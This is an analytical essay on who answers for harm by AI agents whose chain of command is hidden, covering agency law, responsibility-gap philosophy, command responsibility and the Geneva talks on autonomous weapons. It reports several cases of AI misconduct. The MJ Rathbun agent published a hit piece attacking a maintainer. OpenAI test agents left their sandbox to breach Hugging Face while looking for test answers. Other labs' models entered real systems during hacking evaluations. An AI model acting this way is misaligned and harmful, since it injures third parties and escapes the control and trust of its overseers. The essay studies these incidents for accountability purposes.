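# Who Answers for Harm by Remotely Directed AI Agents When the Chain of Command Is Hidden

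## How an AI agent can cause harm while its principal stays hidden

An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal, then plans and carries out the steps through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a weapon, with little human direction at each step. If those steps injure a third party, the question of who should answer for the injury falls under the same law and moral thought as harm done by people who act for others. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer pays for the civil wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under command responsibility, a court can convict a military superior who failed to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Where many people contributed to one harm, theories of distributed responsibility offer ways to divide responsibility among them.

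Lawyers and philosophers developed these ideas for situations in which the employer, commander or contributors could usually be identified, but the people behind an AI agent often can't be. An agent can act in public under an invented name while the person who started it is in another country, unknown to everyone the agent deals with. The line of instruction between them is an opaque chain of command if anyone giving orders has concealed or disguised themselves, or if nobody recorded the orders.

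People have long hired others to do harm for them, but police can arrest the hired person, who may name the paymaster in return for a lighter sentence. An AI agent can't be offered that deal, and it may have no record of who instructed it. It can also keep working long after that person has stopped paying attention, so days may pass between the last human instruction and the harmful act. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes this persistence as the defining feature of the current wave of AI, in which systems operate on standing instructions, run without anyone prompting them, and take real-world actions for a user.

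### The parties, and what each can see

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The operator configures and runs the agent, which means choosing its software, writing its standing instructions, giving it accounts and passwords, and being able to switch it off. Often one person is both, such as a hobbyist who runs an agent at home to sort her email. But a principal can also hire someone, who may hire someone else, and anyone hired who passes the job along is an intermediary. The model provider is the company that hosts the AI model an agent calls, and it keeps logs tied to an account. An agent may start further agents, called subagents, and give each a piece of the work. The victim is anyone who is harmed, whether or not the principal had them in mind.

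With an ordinary chatbot, one company is both the operator and the model provider, but agent software separates the two roles. OpenClaw, a popular program for running one's own agent, contains no AI model. *OpenClaw is an AI beast* explains that the program works as a gateway, which stores the user's customisation and connects to any number of models, from the big commercial ones to free ones. The operator therefore holds the instructions, while one or more providers run the models. An operator who runs a free model on a private machine has no outside provider, so no company holds a log.

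The table gives the usual position. A careful operator or a nosy intermediary will know more than this.

| Party | Has access to | Usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | The result, and whatever the people below report back | The agent's individual actions; often the identity of the victim |
| Intermediary | A payment, a contact address, the request as the client phrased it | The client's real name and motive; what the agent did afterwards |
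| Operator | The configuration, the accounts, and the activity logs if anyone keeps them | The purpose behind a request that came through an intermediary |
| Model provider | The account details, and the text that passes through its own model | The person behind the account; text sent to other providers; the effects in the world |
| Agent | Its instructions, its files, the responses of its tools | Any means of checking where an instruction came from |
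| Subagent | The task as the agent above worded it | The original instruction |
| Victim | The damage, and perhaps an account name | Everyone else in the table |

Instructions and reports both lose detail as they pass through a chain of agents. A subagent filling in a web form may be working from a single line of text that doesn't show who wanted the task done or why, while the principal gets a message that the job is finished. This can happen without anyone planning it, but a person who wants to hide can easily make the chain harder to trace by paying through a broker, opening accounts under made-up names, or spreading the work over several providers so that each holds only a fragment of the record. Model providers then often hold the best evidence, and the victim does not know which ones to ask.

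### Two invented cases

In the broker case, a client who never gives a name pays a broker to get a competitor's listing removed from an online marketplace. The broker rents an agent from a small firm that runs such agents for customers, forwards the request in one sentence, and turns to other work. The agent finds that the marketplace suspends sellers quickly after safety complaints, so it opens a batch of accounts and files false abuse reports from them. The marketplace takes down the competitor's whole shop, not just the listing, and hospitals that buy from the competitor cannot order from it for several days. Neither the client nor the broker gave the agent any instruction about lying. The competitor's only leads are the names on the abuse reports, which are fictitious.

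In the clinic case, an armed group fights in a civil war as a proxy for a foreign state, which pays and equips it. An AI agent directs the group's drone, choosing its route and target based on a general instruction to destroy the enemy's supply points in the district. The instruction arrives over an encrypted link from an office abroad. A local commander launches the drone and can recall it for part of the flight. The agent classifies a clinic as a supply point, the drone strikes it, and patients and staff die. No one mentions a clinic in any of the messages. The survivors have pieces of an unmarked aircraft. The local commander knows the office only by a call sign, and the foreign state denies any part in the war.

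### Three questions that people run together

People discussing cases like these tend to conflate three questions: who gave the instruction, whether the law attributes the agent's act to that person, and whether that person was at fault.

The identification problem is not knowing which person or organisation is behind an agent. This is a question of fact, which investigators try to settle with payment records, account data, seized phones and confessions. They may never succeed, even when the law is clear. Identifying the person also doesn't establish exactly what they asked for. If the client in the broker case came forward, people could still disagree about whether "get it removed" covered false reports.

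Legal attribution means treating an agent's act as a known person's own act, or holding that person liable for it. Even if the supplier learns every name in the chain, a court must still decide who is legally responsible for the false reports: the client who wanted the result, the broker who passed on the order, or the firm that ran the agent. It might hold all of them liable, or none. Courts in two countries could decide differently on the same facts.

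Fault concerns the person's own conduct and state of mind: what they intended, what they knew, and how much care they took. Fault and attribution can each exist without the other. An employer may owe money for a delivery driver's crash even though it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. The officer abroad who sends vague taskings and never asks what the drone hit may deserve a good deal of blame, yet no court may have the power to try that officer.

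The remedy depends on what went wrong. If nobody can identify the client, better records and identity checks might help, but a new liability rule will not. If the client is known but no rule covers their conduct, more logging is a waste of effort. If the client is known and the law does cover their conduct, but they acted with reasonable care, the remaining question is whether they should pay for the harm anyway.

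Paying is only one way to answer for a harm. Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment by the state. The prosecution must normally prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious crimes it must also prove mens rea, the mental state the crime requires, such as intent or knowledge. In a civil case the victim sues, usually for money, and in common-law countries wins if the claim is more likely true than not. Some civil rules impose liability without fault. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which can differ from what a court decides. A person can deserve blame without having broken a law, and a company can pay a judgment for an accident that was nobody's fault. The hospital supplier would probably accept money from any firm in the chain that has it, but the families of the people killed in the clinic seem less likely to.

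### MJ Rathbun: an operator without a name

In February 2026, an AI agent targeted a software maintainer who did not know whom he was dealing with. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and reviews code that strangers submit on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open software. Willison (2026) describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change that promised a minor gain in speed, in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". The code was plainly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent behind the account, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

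The post was about 1,100 words long. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent went through Shambaugh's earlier contributions, used them to portray him as a hypocrite and accused him of selfishness. When that article appeared, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed it. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh quoted the operator's statement at length in his own post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

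The operator described running the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its assignment was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to set its own recurring reminders for nearly everything and to keep a blog, so that the operator could read about the work there instead of dealing with messages. When the agent did report that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. By this account, when the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

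In the AI Incident Database's copy of the denial, the operator says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is almost certainly missing, since the operator has just denied instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh and goes on to deny reviewing the post. These few lines are nearly all the direct evidence of what the operator ordered, and they come from someone whom nobody can cross-examine.

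The standing instructions are somewhat better documented, because the operator published the file that set the agent's personality. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and should have strong opinions and not back down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. Nothing in it calls for an attack on anyone. The file's authorship is uncertain, because OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. These two lines seem most relevant to what happened, and it may be that no human wrote them. In that case, a search for the person who gave the instruction would end at the agent's own edits, and it would be more useful to ask why the operator let the agent edit its instructions with so little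 supervision.

The operator had also switched between models from several providers, which left no single company with the full picture of what the agent was doing. Shambaugh's wording doesn't make clear whether this was intentional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents it as intentional. Intent would matter in judging fault, since people routinely switch models for price or quality, but an investigator would find the logs split among several companies either way.

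Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. His evidence for autonomy included a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, covering the code submission, the attack and a later apology, and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's anonymity, the lack of activity logs beyond what GitHub shows, and the operator's interest in seeming less involved weigh against autonomy. These are one man's estimates, but as the target he had more reason than most to suspect a human enemy, which gives some weight to his view that the agent probably acted on its own.

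Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. He has the operator's account of the set-up, a copy of the instructions and an apology of sorts, but the public still does not know the operator's name. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. That conduct can be assessed without deciding how autonomous the agent was.

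### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a known company and no order

In July, by contrast, the organisation behind the agents identified itself within days of the first public report, and nobody in it had ordered the harm.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for a large part of the industry, announced on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. From more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the whole operation, but not whose system it was, or whether the intruder had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one. A commercial model would have left logs at some company, while a freely available one might have left none outside the intruder's own machines. Hugging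 Face reported the matter to law enforcement, but on 20 July press coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name the attacker.

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The company had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. For the test, it had switched off some of the usual safeguards and put the models in a closed environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. It also reported that the agents took production credentials, read some private data and downloaded four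 private code repositories.

If its account is right, OpenAI did not know about any of this while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unexpected behaviour in a test run, but the people who investigated it saw no link to the news. They made the connection on 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face to replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced in its own clean-up. OpenAI (2026) publicly named itself on 21 July.

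During those first days, OpenAI did not know that it was the agents' principal. It was also the operator and the model provider, so its role was not hidden by brokers or false names. Hugging Face could not see who was behind the agents, and OpenAI was not monitoring them closely enough to see where they had gone. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

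No human ordered the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's exercise prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation against targets inside the test, and Hugging Face was not one of them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first known incident in which an AI system acting outside its developer's intentions picked a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. The paper contrasts it with a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, made public in November 2025, in which the AI model Claude performed most of the operations while humans directed and oversaw it. That campaign, much like the clinic case, had a chain of command with people at the top who wanted to stay hidden. The July intrusion is therefore useful for studying distance and opacity, but it offers little evidence about how to identify someone who gave an order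 and wants to hide it.

Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the case showed the problem of "misspecified goals" and that the model "wasn't malicious". That seems a fair description of the model, but it does not clear the company, because somebody specified the goals, chose which safeguards to remove and decided how much to trust the closed environment. Much of the evidence on those decisions comes from OpenAI itself, although it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess how the models behaved. Covino and colleagues judge that the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds of the California, Illinois and New York laws that cover such events, so OpenAI had some choice about whether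 to speak at all, and what the public learns depends on what the companies volunteer.

### Victims who had noticed nothing

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that built and helped run the tests. The chain therefore included an intermediary, and each company was mistaken about what the other had set up. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published. Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that it had been broken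 into, neither had noticed anything, so they had no reason to ask who had been in their systems until Anthropic told them.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models, saying that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident from January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It found that the models' reasoning had leaned towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task. The revision matters for deciding who is at fault, because a misconfigured network suggests carelessness by whoever set up the test, whereas a model that tends to explain away warning signs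 raises the question of what its developer should have found before putting it in the test.

Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed that incident to a configuration error, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had. Google's case became public last, on 18 September, about four months after the break-ins. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May during a test by Irregular, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model stopped in all three instances after identifying the companies as real,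 and that Google had made sure they were told. Irregular said it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July.

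## The claim that nobody can fairly be blamed, and the reply that institutions create the gap

Once OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had come forward, the public knew whose agents had carried out the break-ins, but not whether anyone deserved blame for them. Some philosophers hold that when a machine is sufficiently autonomous, investigators could learn who was involved and what each person did, and still find nobody they could fairly blame. They call this a responsibility gap. It seems someone should answer for the harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. If they are right, better records and identity checks would not close the gap, and a court that convicted someone anyway would be choosing a scapegoat. Most of the debate about responsibility gaps has been about weapons.

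### Control and foresight

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns in use comes to behave in ways that nobody wrote into it and that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
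3. So neither of them is responsible for the harm that such behaviour causes.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. Some of this harm is nevertheless of a kind for which someone ought to answer.

The opening premise matches ordinary practice, since few people would blame a driver for a brake failure that no inspection could have found. Matthias mostly defended the claim about learning. In a conventional program, a programmer writes each rule and can reread it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody chose individually and that can't be read as rules. If the machine also keeps learning by trial and error after delivery, then mistakes are part of how it improves, and its maker can't eliminate them all by testing beforehand. Matthias thought that society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that existing ideas of responsibility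 would not cover some of the harm.

Today's AI agents fit this description slightly differently. The models behind most of them don't change while they work, but the agents write notes and instructions that steer what they do next, as MJ Rathbun may have done in its personality file.

Still, an operator who cannot predict which act will go wrong, or when, may know that an unsupervised agent with a public blog will eventually publish something it shouldn't. People often deserve blame for running a known kind of risk, so Matthias's argument, though convincing about the particular act, is much less convincing about the kind of harm.

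### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signaled that they want to surrender. The aircraft attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, and Sparrow asked who is responsible for the crime when there is no pilot.

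If the programmer warned the military that the system could attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever chose to use it. A system that has learned from experience may also make choices that the programmer neither intended nor could predict. Sparrow compared blaming the programmer in that case to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Most armies would hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place, and answers for them if they do. Sparrow thought this fair as long as the weapon's behaviour follows from the order. The more the machine chooses its own targets, the less the order explains what happened, and the less fair it is to blame the officer. He also argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment must be something they can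 suffer. He found it hard to imagine a machine suffering punishment.

The argument depends on a middle range of autonomy, in which a machine is independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not developed enough to bear any itself. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, whom their commanders can't fully control and who are too young to be fully responsible. The comparison also weakens his argument, because people readily blame the adults who send children to fight.

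Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. His conclusion depends on a further premise, that it is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody justly responsible for the deaths. He argued that respecting the enemy means valuing their lives enough that some person takes responsibility for ending them. A reader who rejects the premise could accept his argument about the three candidates for blame and conclude only that war now includes a new kind of accident.

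### From a moral gap to a proposed ban

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic turned this worry into a legal case for banning autonomous weapons. They accepted that a commander who deploys such a weapon in order to kill civilians commits an ordinary war crime. But if a weapon killed civilians and nobody had meant it to, prosecutors would struggle because they could not show that any person intended the killing. The two organisations doubted that command responsibility would help, partly because that doctrine requires a subordinate who can commit a crime.

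Civil suits seemed little more promising. In the United States, immunity protects the armed forces and often their contractors, and victims of a war abroad would seldom have the money or evidence to prove that a product was defective. A no-fault scheme could pay victims, but the organisations thought it would not hold anyone to account. They called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

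Some of these obstacles have little to do with autonomy, because the same immunities can protect the maker of a missile fired from a crewed aircraft. A legislature could lift them without banning any weapon. The argument from criminal law is stronger, because a statute cannot create an intention that nobody had. But many legal systems punish people who cause death through recklessness or gross negligence, and states could create a comparable offence of deploying a weapon without adequate testing.

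### The reply: somebody chose to deploy it

People who deny the accountability gap start from the decision to use the machine. Somebody chose the task, the setting and how much testing was enough. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military ethics, argues that any such gap is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not of the technology.

The strongest form of this reply reverses Matthias's argument that a machine's unpredictability excuses the people around it. Filler counts that unpredictability against whoever deployed the machine. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. Commanders who understand a system well enough to predict its behavior in a given place can't claim to be surprised when it behaves that way, and those who don't understand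 it are responsible for using it when they should not have. Filler adds that a simpler weapon may be ethically preferable to a more advanced one that nobody can predict.

Filler also cites a US Navy captain who loses her command because of a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep in her cabin. This example proves less than he wants. Losing a command is a consequence of holding an office, and a navy can remove a captain for running a poor ship without thinking she deserves prison for the deaths. A rule that the captain answers for everything on board can determine whom to dismiss, but it doesn't answer Matthias and Sparrow's question of who deserves blame.

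Several philosophers challenge the gap argument more directly. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that people can be morally responsible because they are in command. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology as it has to other things.

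In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the main moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly among the people a war endangers. On that view, a weapon might meet a fair standard and still kill someone who should have lived. There may be nobody to blame for the death, but that would not show that using the weapon was wrong. This reply seems the most candid, because it accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame and denies only that this is a reason for a ban.

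The two sides recommend similar measures despite their different conclusions. Nicholas Carroll, writing in February 2026 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, thinks we may never eliminate the gap entirely. He describes an operator under time pressure who approves a mistaken strike because the system reports high confidence. The error came from statistical interactions that no human could have predicted. He proposes decision logs, better training, and clear rules on who validates, approves and monitors a system, and Filler asks for much the same. They disagree about whether a gap remains when everyone has done all this properly and the machine still kills the wrong people.

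How often nobody can fairly be blamed is an empirical question, and the July intrusion into Hugging Face suggests that outsiders can easily overestimate it. The intrusion could have passed for a clear case of a responsibility gap until OpenAI's account showed how much had depended on choices by its staff. It is debatable whether those choices were negligent.

### Who is to blame for the clinic

The agent in the clinic case misidentifies a building, whereas Sparrow's aircraft isn't mistaken about its target when it bombs soldiers who have plainly surrendered. Sparrow also allowed that if a weapon hits the wrong target because of a limitation its users knew about, they are responsible for having used it anyway. It is widely known that targeting systems sometimes misclassify buildings, so his argument is weaker in the clinic case than it first appears.

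Under Filler's approach, an inquiry would look at what the office abroad and the local commander did before the strike. The office's instruction covered a whole district and included no list of medical sites to avoid. Perhaps nobody had tested the system on buildings in that region. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, which then flags ordinary civilian life in the countryside. The local commander's power to recall the drone was of little use if the commander could not see which target it had chosen. There was considerable fault in this case, most of it at the office.

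But suppose the office had been careful. It had tested the system in the district, loaded a current list of medical sites, confined the drone to a small area for a few hours, and had good evidence that the building was an ammunition store. The clinic had moved in that morning. It is hard to say who deserves blame. A human pilot with the same information might well have bombed the building too, and few people would think the pilot's innocence showed a flaw in our idea of responsibility. A defender of Sparrow could answer that a pilot might have noticed patients at the door, which is a good reason to want a pilot but doesn't make anyone guilty.

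### Concealment is a separate difficulty

Sparrow's argument does not depend on the encrypted link and the call sign that hide who sent the instruction, and refuting it would not help identify that person. If the officer abroad publicly admitted sending the instruction, Sparrow's puzzle would be just as hard, because he was asking whether it is fair to blame a person whose name everyone knows. If the foreign state had instead hired a human pilot through the same anonymous office, and the pilot had knowingly bombed the clinic, someone would clearly be to blame, but the survivors still could not say who had sent the pilot.

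Filler comes closer to the problem when he writes of cyber operations that "the difficulty lies in attribution, not in ethics," and he treats attribution mechanisms as ethically secondary. For survivors of the clinic strike, attribution is most of the difficulty, though treating it as secondary makes sense if the aim is to show that leaders keep their duties whatever technology they use. Filler also wants tamper-resistant logs and insists that accountability must never be anonymous. This is good advice for an armed force that wants to know who approved what, but a state that fights through a proxy so that it can deny taking part wants to keep that information hidden.

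Concealment can also make a responsibility gap seem to exist where there is none. While the principal stays hidden, outsiders can't distinguish a strike that nobody could have prevented from one that a careless or malicious officer caused, and the officer has good reason to let them believe it was unpreventable. Filler worries that AI could become a "moral car wash" for leaders, who would come to see violence as authorised by the system rather than as their own. A hidden sponsor could give the public the same excuse.

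### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. They divide along similar lines to the philosophers. Reuters reported, in a story ThePrint carried in March 2026, that the United States and Russia were among those arguing that existing law is enough. Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the treaty's expert group on these weapons, said others wanted new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps.

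On 21 November 2026 the member states told the expert group to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the compromise to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States, the latter of which preferred voluntary norms. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had made a stronger proposal, that states negotiate a treaty and finish a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

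They also have a good deal of draft wording. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of December 2025, includes a part on responsibility. Under it, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The draft requires states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control, and to have effective internal means of investigating incidents. Like Sparrow, it rules out blaming the machine. But it makes people answerable for their decisions, and the gap argument is about harm that nobody's decision seems to explain.

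Other parts of the draft do more to meet the argument. They prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. Matthias thought that people are not responsible when they lack foresight and control, but under these provisions a state without that foresight and control should not be using the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says explicitly that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control.

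The expert group replaced this draft with a report that it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty, lead author of *Mind the Gap*, had urged governments to keep the requirement for a "responsible chain of command" and the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets. Her statement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), supports a mix of prohibitions and regulations, with a further prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia said on 3 September that it welcomed the latest revision's continued coverage of human responsibility, accountability and a human chain of command. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends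 with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The adopted definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the definition depends on what the system can do, the clinic drone would probably qualify even though its commander could recall it for part of the flight. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, raises a difficulty with this definition. In a network of sensors and analysis software, the components that find and attack a target may vary from one strike to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. It may then be just as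 unclear whose chain of command is supposed to be responsible for it.

Two provisions dropped from the drafts would have mattered for the clinic. The first limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to restore this limit, because a civilian object in temporary military use may have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. An armed group's supply point is often an ordinary building, and the limit would have barred the agent from looking for such buildings.

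The other was in the December draft, which would have barred states from transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The chair removed what appears to be the same paragraph on 3 September, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He said it could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that such weapons are passed on or diverted. A ban on transfer would apply to the foreign state for supplying the drone, whoever sent the instruction. The survivors may never learn who sent it, but they have pieces of the aircraft that may help identify the supplier.

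## Command responsibility: blaming the superior who failed to prevent the harm

A ban on transfers would bind the state that supplied the clinic drone, while command responsibility applies to individual superiors. A court can convict them even if they gave no order and were far away when their subordinates committed the crimes. Lawyers also call the doctrine superior responsibility, since it now covers civilian superiors as well as military officers. Some lawyers think it could close the responsibility gap for AI, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the superior wanted the harm.

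### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The leading early case concerned Tomoyuki Yamashita, the general who commanded Japan's Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. His troops murdered many civilians and prisoners. The first of the prosecution's 123 items alleged that soldiers had killed more than 25,000 unarmed people in Batangas Province. Prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" the atrocities, but not with ordering any of them. According to the Supreme Court's later opinion, which Justia reproduces, an American military commission of five officers heard 286 witnesses and, on 7 December 1945, sentenced him to hang.

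Yamashita asked the US Supreme Court to intervene, and it refused in 1946. Chief Justice Stone reasoned that the law of war could hardly protect civilians if the commander of an invading army were free to ignore what his soldiers did. In extracts that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints as *United States, In re Yamashita*, he describes a commander's "affirmative duty" to take measures that are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances. The Court did not weigh the evidence on whether Yamashita had taken such measures. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and break up his army, and had then charged him with failing to control it.

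Murphy's complaint applies to anyone blamed for troops or machines they could not reach. A 1901 American army order in the Philippines had already held that an officer was guilty of failing to prevent a murder only if he had the power to prevent it. Later texts kept the commander's duty and tried to define what a superior must have known and been able to do to be held responsible.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions put command responsibility into a treaty in 1977. Under the ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and who failed to take all feasible measures within their power. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches.

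The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia then had to decide who counts as a superior. Its main case on this question concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. Prosecutors said Zejnil Delalić, who commanded a tactical group of the Bosnian army, had authority over the camp. The trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution argued on appeal that forms of influence should be enough, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal.

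The appeals judges disagreed and upheld the acquittal in February 2001. In *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an extract published by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, they reasoned that a superior must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent subordinates' offences or punish the offenders. They found too little support in state practice and earlier judgments for a test based on substantial influence. The tribunal did convict Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, based on the authority he actually exercised.

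### What a prosecutor has to prove

The fullest version of the rule is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Part (a) covers military commanders and anyone "effectively acting as a military commander" (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*).

The prosecutor must show that the accused had effective control over the people who committed the crimes. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists ten signs of effective control that ICC judges have drawn from earlier cases. They include giving orders that people obey, disciplining or removing fighters, sending units into battle and pulling them out, and controlling weapons and money. The phrase has a different meaning in the law on when a state answers for an armed group, where it refers to the state's control over the wrongful act.

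Someone under the accused's control must also have committed, or been about to commit, an offence that the court can try. The accused need not have known that person's identity.

Command responsibility requires that the commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. A commander can therefore be convicted for negligence, which is unusual for crimes this serious.

Finally, the commander must have failed to do everything necessary, reasonable and possible to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities for investigation. These are separate duties, so a commander who hears of a massacre too late to stop it can still be guilty for doing nothing about those who carried it out.

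Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. Lawyers disagree about what this means. A failure to punish can't cause a crime that is already over, and the Yugoslavia tribunal did not require proof of causation. ICC judges' positions have ranged from requiring a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes to requiring no causal link.

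### People in charge without a rank

Both the tribunals and the Rome Statute recognize commanders who were never formally appointed. A militia leader whose fighters obey him, for example, has de facto command. Formal rank creates only a presumption of control, which the accused can rebut by showing that the troops ignored his orders.

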